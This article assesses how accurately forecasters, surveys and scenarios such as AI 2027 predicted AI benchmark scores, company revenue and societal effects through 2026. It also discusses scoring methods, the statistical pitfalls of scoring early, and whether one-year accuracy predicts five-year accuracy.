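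For example, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium by the end of 2025. The median answer was 60%. OpenAI did raise the rating, so this forecast scored (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If OpenAI hadn't, the forecast would have scored 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

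AI Digest asked similar questions about other risks. The median answers were 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised both ratings, so the answers score 0.12 and 0.49. The average for the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, even though two of the three answers were on the right side of 50%. A fair comparison needs many questions because one very wrong answer can outweigh several that were moderately good.

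Brier scores are comparable only when the questions are similarly difficult. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for a Metaculus tournament on AI that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event an 82% chance would score about the same, because the 18% of events that didn't happen would worsen the score considerably. On easier questions, the same forecaster could give 95%, still be calibrated, and score about 0.05.

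To score forecasts of quantities, such as benchmark scores, evaluators can compare the medians with the outcomes or check whether forecasters' 80% intervals contained the outcome about 80% of the time. The Brier score doesn't apply directly to these forecasts.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of difficult problems from high-school competitions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% by mid-2025. The best score reached about 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

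The size of this error depended partly on luck. Google published Minerva, the model responsible, in the last days of June 2022. If Google had waited another week, the forecasts for June would have been much closer to the outcome.

Steinhardt kept scoring forecasts until mid-2023, adding his own and those of Metaculus users. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. General forecasting skill was apparently not enough when a field had just begun to move faster than its history suggested.

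The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Those 38 include questions about renewable energy and bioweapons as well as AI.

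The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH and on two other tests of language models, MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Most of the tournament's subjects were unrelated to AI, so the overall tie is consistent with Steinhardt's finding that AI researchers learned faster.

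### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly in the last weeks of 2024 and early 2025. It found them through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were far from a random sample. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
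|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
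| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. For revenue and public concern combined, only 65% did. The OSWorld figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

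The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by accident. In late December 2024, while people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out about 30 points too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median was 40%, which was close to the outcome because the two groups' errors were in opposite directions.

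Cybench was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was badly wrong. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because regulators might take an interest, so their forecasts were about what companies would publish as much as what models could do.

The revenue error had several possible causes. AI Digest gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the shortfall.

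The median forecast of public concern about AI, by contrast, was three times too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within a year.

### LEAP questions resolved or overtaken

Most questions put to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, resolve in 2030 or later, but a few near-term ones have already resolved. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The measured figure was 5.7%.

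If tasks and hours are roughly the same measure, the panel's short-term forecast was too cautious, but adoption is only a little ahead of its long-term forecast. The median expert expected 18% of work hours in 2030, and steady growth towards that figure from late 2024 would give 5.3% at the end of 2025.

The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that experts are substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a later score of 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but each problem changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

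Scoring only the forecasts that results have already exceeded also gives a one-sided picture. If someone predicts that a score will reach 33% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 shows that the forecast was too low, but no result in 2026 can show that it was too high, because the score could still rise by 2030. Suppose half of a panel's forecasts for 2030 are too low and half are too high. Anyone who scores the panel early will find only forecasts that were too low, and will wrongly conclude that the panel always underestimates progress.

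### How fast is reality moving compared with AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario, isn't a set of probabilities, so its creators grade it by pace. A simple way to compute one is

pace = (change that happened) / (change the scenario predicted by the same date)

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was 19% as fast as predicted. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as revenue, it makes more sense to compare the predicted and actual numbers of doublings.

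The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

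The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined the results. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the forecasters thought that counting every prediction equally gave that subject too much weight. They therefore grouped the predictions by subject first, which gave between 58% and 66%. The forecasters were scoring their own predictions, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that gave lower scores.

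The time horizon result depended on whether progress was compared with the 2025 model or with the graph the forecasters had published, which showed a steeper path because of an error. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which events went as fast as in the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

The lowest score was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the group had overestimated uplift at the start. That error could produce a low score even if the group predicted the growth in uplift correctly. As an invented example, suppose the forecasters thought uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and would rise to 1.6, but it actually started at 1.05 and rose to 1.35. They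 predicted the rise of 0.3 correctly, but measured from their mistaken starting value, uplift rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted change.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

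Revenue, meanwhile, had exceeded the scenario's forecast. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion in that month.

The group's biggest error was its forecast of public attention, which had hardly changed according to the poll it chose. The group suspects that the poll is a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. A reader of the update by Lifland and colleagues trusted the poll more, since people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it. Another suggestion was to leave public attention out, because AI doesn't improve more slowly when fewer people notice it. That would be reasonable for estimating when AI will automate coding, but it would remove the forecasters' worst result from an assessment of how well they understand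 the world.

The scenario's descriptions of events in 2025 were fairly accurate. As it predicted, agents for everyday errands existed but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly. It was less accurate about mid-2026, when it predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort. It also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimated the actual lead at two months or less.

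### A record without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The writers don't give probabilities, so these totals can't show whether they are good forecasters. If each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, the expected number of hits would be 14 and 33 would be excellent, but 33 would be ordinary if each had a 50% chance. The writers say most of their predictions concern unlikely events, which is plausible for items such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

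Partial hits leave room for generous grading. The 2025 predictions produced five partial hits, the most of any year, and only two full ones. The writers publish their reason for each verdict and never change the predictions' original wording, so sceptical readers can regrade the list.

Many of the predictions that missed were right about the direction but too early. In 2023 the writers predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this wrong, though it happened later. An analysis of the earlier predictions gave scores of 75% for company products and adoption, 63% for research, and only 38% each for investment and geopolitics. The last two groups have just four predictions each, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

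### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

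Todd counts three of his own five numerical forecasts as within his stated intervals and two as much too slow. His LEAP forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best model scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where he predicted six hours and most of the panel expected about three.

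He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A forecast that adds only two more points after 4% will be far too low.

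The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86, where the worst possible score is 1.

### Did nearly everyone underestimate progress?

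Other sets of forecasts had more mixed results. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey was about right on benchmarks. Cotra came third out of the 421 participants despite overestimating most of the benchmark results. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In a 2016 survey, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers in 2023 and judged that, overall, they had got the pace of progress "just right".

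Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. The next table gives the direction of each group's errors by type of question.

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Revenue and economic measures | Wider society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament before ChatGPT | Too low | Slightly too high | – |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | About right, except Cybench | Much too low | Public concern too high |
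| LEAP, questions answered so far | Too low | Superforecasters too low on revenue | AI-assisted work too low |
| *AI 2027*, up to August 2026 | Too high on SWE-bench | Too low on revenue | Public attention too high |
| Todd | Much too low on two | Possibly too high on revenue | Right to expect little change in GDP and jobs |

The first row comes from Open Philanthropy, which found that forecasters in the tournament had overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers, and economic measures. Before 2025, forecasters tended to underestimate what models could do and overestimate these related trends. Since then, revenue forecasts have stopped fitting that pattern, but benchmark forecasts have stopped fitting it only for some groups.

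Todd's evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a test score because customers have to pay, but it measures what they spend rather than what they gain. At the one software company where researchers measured both, spending on agents has grown much faster than output.

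Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence of skill, because large economies rarely change dramatically within 18 months. Still, it is false that almost everyone underestimated AI's effect on jobs and growth.

Very few forecasts about everyday autonomy have been scored, too few to say whether people expect too much or too little. Cotra registered some for the end of 2026. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations, and a similar chance that it would not yet manage a wedding for 100. Her list has only ten such tasks, and she plans to rely on friends' judgement for some of them because a direct test would be expensive.

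The number of questions also exaggerates the evidence. The same few models set the records on every benchmark, so one unexpectedly good model makes many forecasts too low at once. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. The value of 0.5 is only illustrative, but Epoch AI does find that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with those on the other benchmarks in the survey. Forecasts can also share a cause of error. Todd calls his doubt about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last "a big reason" why his earlier forecasts were too slow, and the same doubt would make anyone too low on many questions at once. To that extent, the past 18 months are a single test of whether people expected the trend to continue.

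Todd can rank superforecasters and experts fairly because both groups answered the same LEAP questions. Company leaders didn't take part, so he had to judge them by their public statements. This introduces problems of selection and vague wording, which make his finding that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic the least secure of his results.

His broad conclusion holds for mathematics, difficult programming problems and AI companies' revenue, at least among LEAP's forecasters. Early scoring exaggerates it somewhat, because several of these questions run until the end of 2026 or later, and until they close, forecasts can be shown to be too low but not too high.

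### From one year to five

Forecasts are less accurate for events further in the future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A five-year forecast covers a period more than five times as long as 300 days.

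An accurate one-year forecast is good evidence that the forecaster knows the current rate of progress, and small differences in that rate lead to large differences later. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, which a good measurement could detect, and by a factor of about 86 after five. If the rate stays the same, a forecaster who gets the first year right can therefore rule out many five-year forecasts.

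Accurate forecasts for one year don't show that a forecaster will be accurate over five. A five-year forecast also depends on whether training budgets keep growing, whether AI speeds up its own development and whether governments intervene. A person can be right about next year's benchmark scores without having considered any of these. Even five good annual forecasts in a row are weaker evidence than one good five-year forecast, because an annual forecaster starts each year from the latest results, while someone who forecasts 2031 today can't correct early errors.

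*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the 2016 survey, cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. If AI continues to resemble those fields, trends will predict its state in 2031 better than they predict the result of any election. But the acceleration in 2024 shows that such a trend can change slope with little warning.

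In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected this later. The second group did very slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. One-year accuracy therefore gives little evidence about which group is right. Forecasters may also agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, for instance, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, was arguing that it would take decades. Epoch AI attributes much of that gap to how much each trusts benchmarks as a sign of general progress.

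*AI 2027* has the same problem. Its most disputed claims concern 2027, when automated research is supposed to speed up progress dramatically. A scenario in which AI improved steadily could have included almost the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. Second Thoughts argues that the two views differ little until AI is close to replacing people at most work. Lifland thinks careful experiments could distinguish them sooner, but he worries that no single result will be clear enough to change many minds.

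Forecasters could learn more from questions about the steps between the near term and the more distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The most useful questions would be those on which people who expect AGI soon disagree with people who expect it later, such as how much unsupervised work a company's agents will complete or how much its research will speed up.

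AI systems may do some of this forecasting themselves. One won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on world events, in September 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to find out how well they do on less ordinary ones, including conditional forecasts. Developers can also give a system only old data and rerun it on past questions, which is impossible with a human forecaster. A fair five-year test, though, requires an underlying model trained on nothing from the past five years, and the language models of 2021 were far too weak to forecast well.
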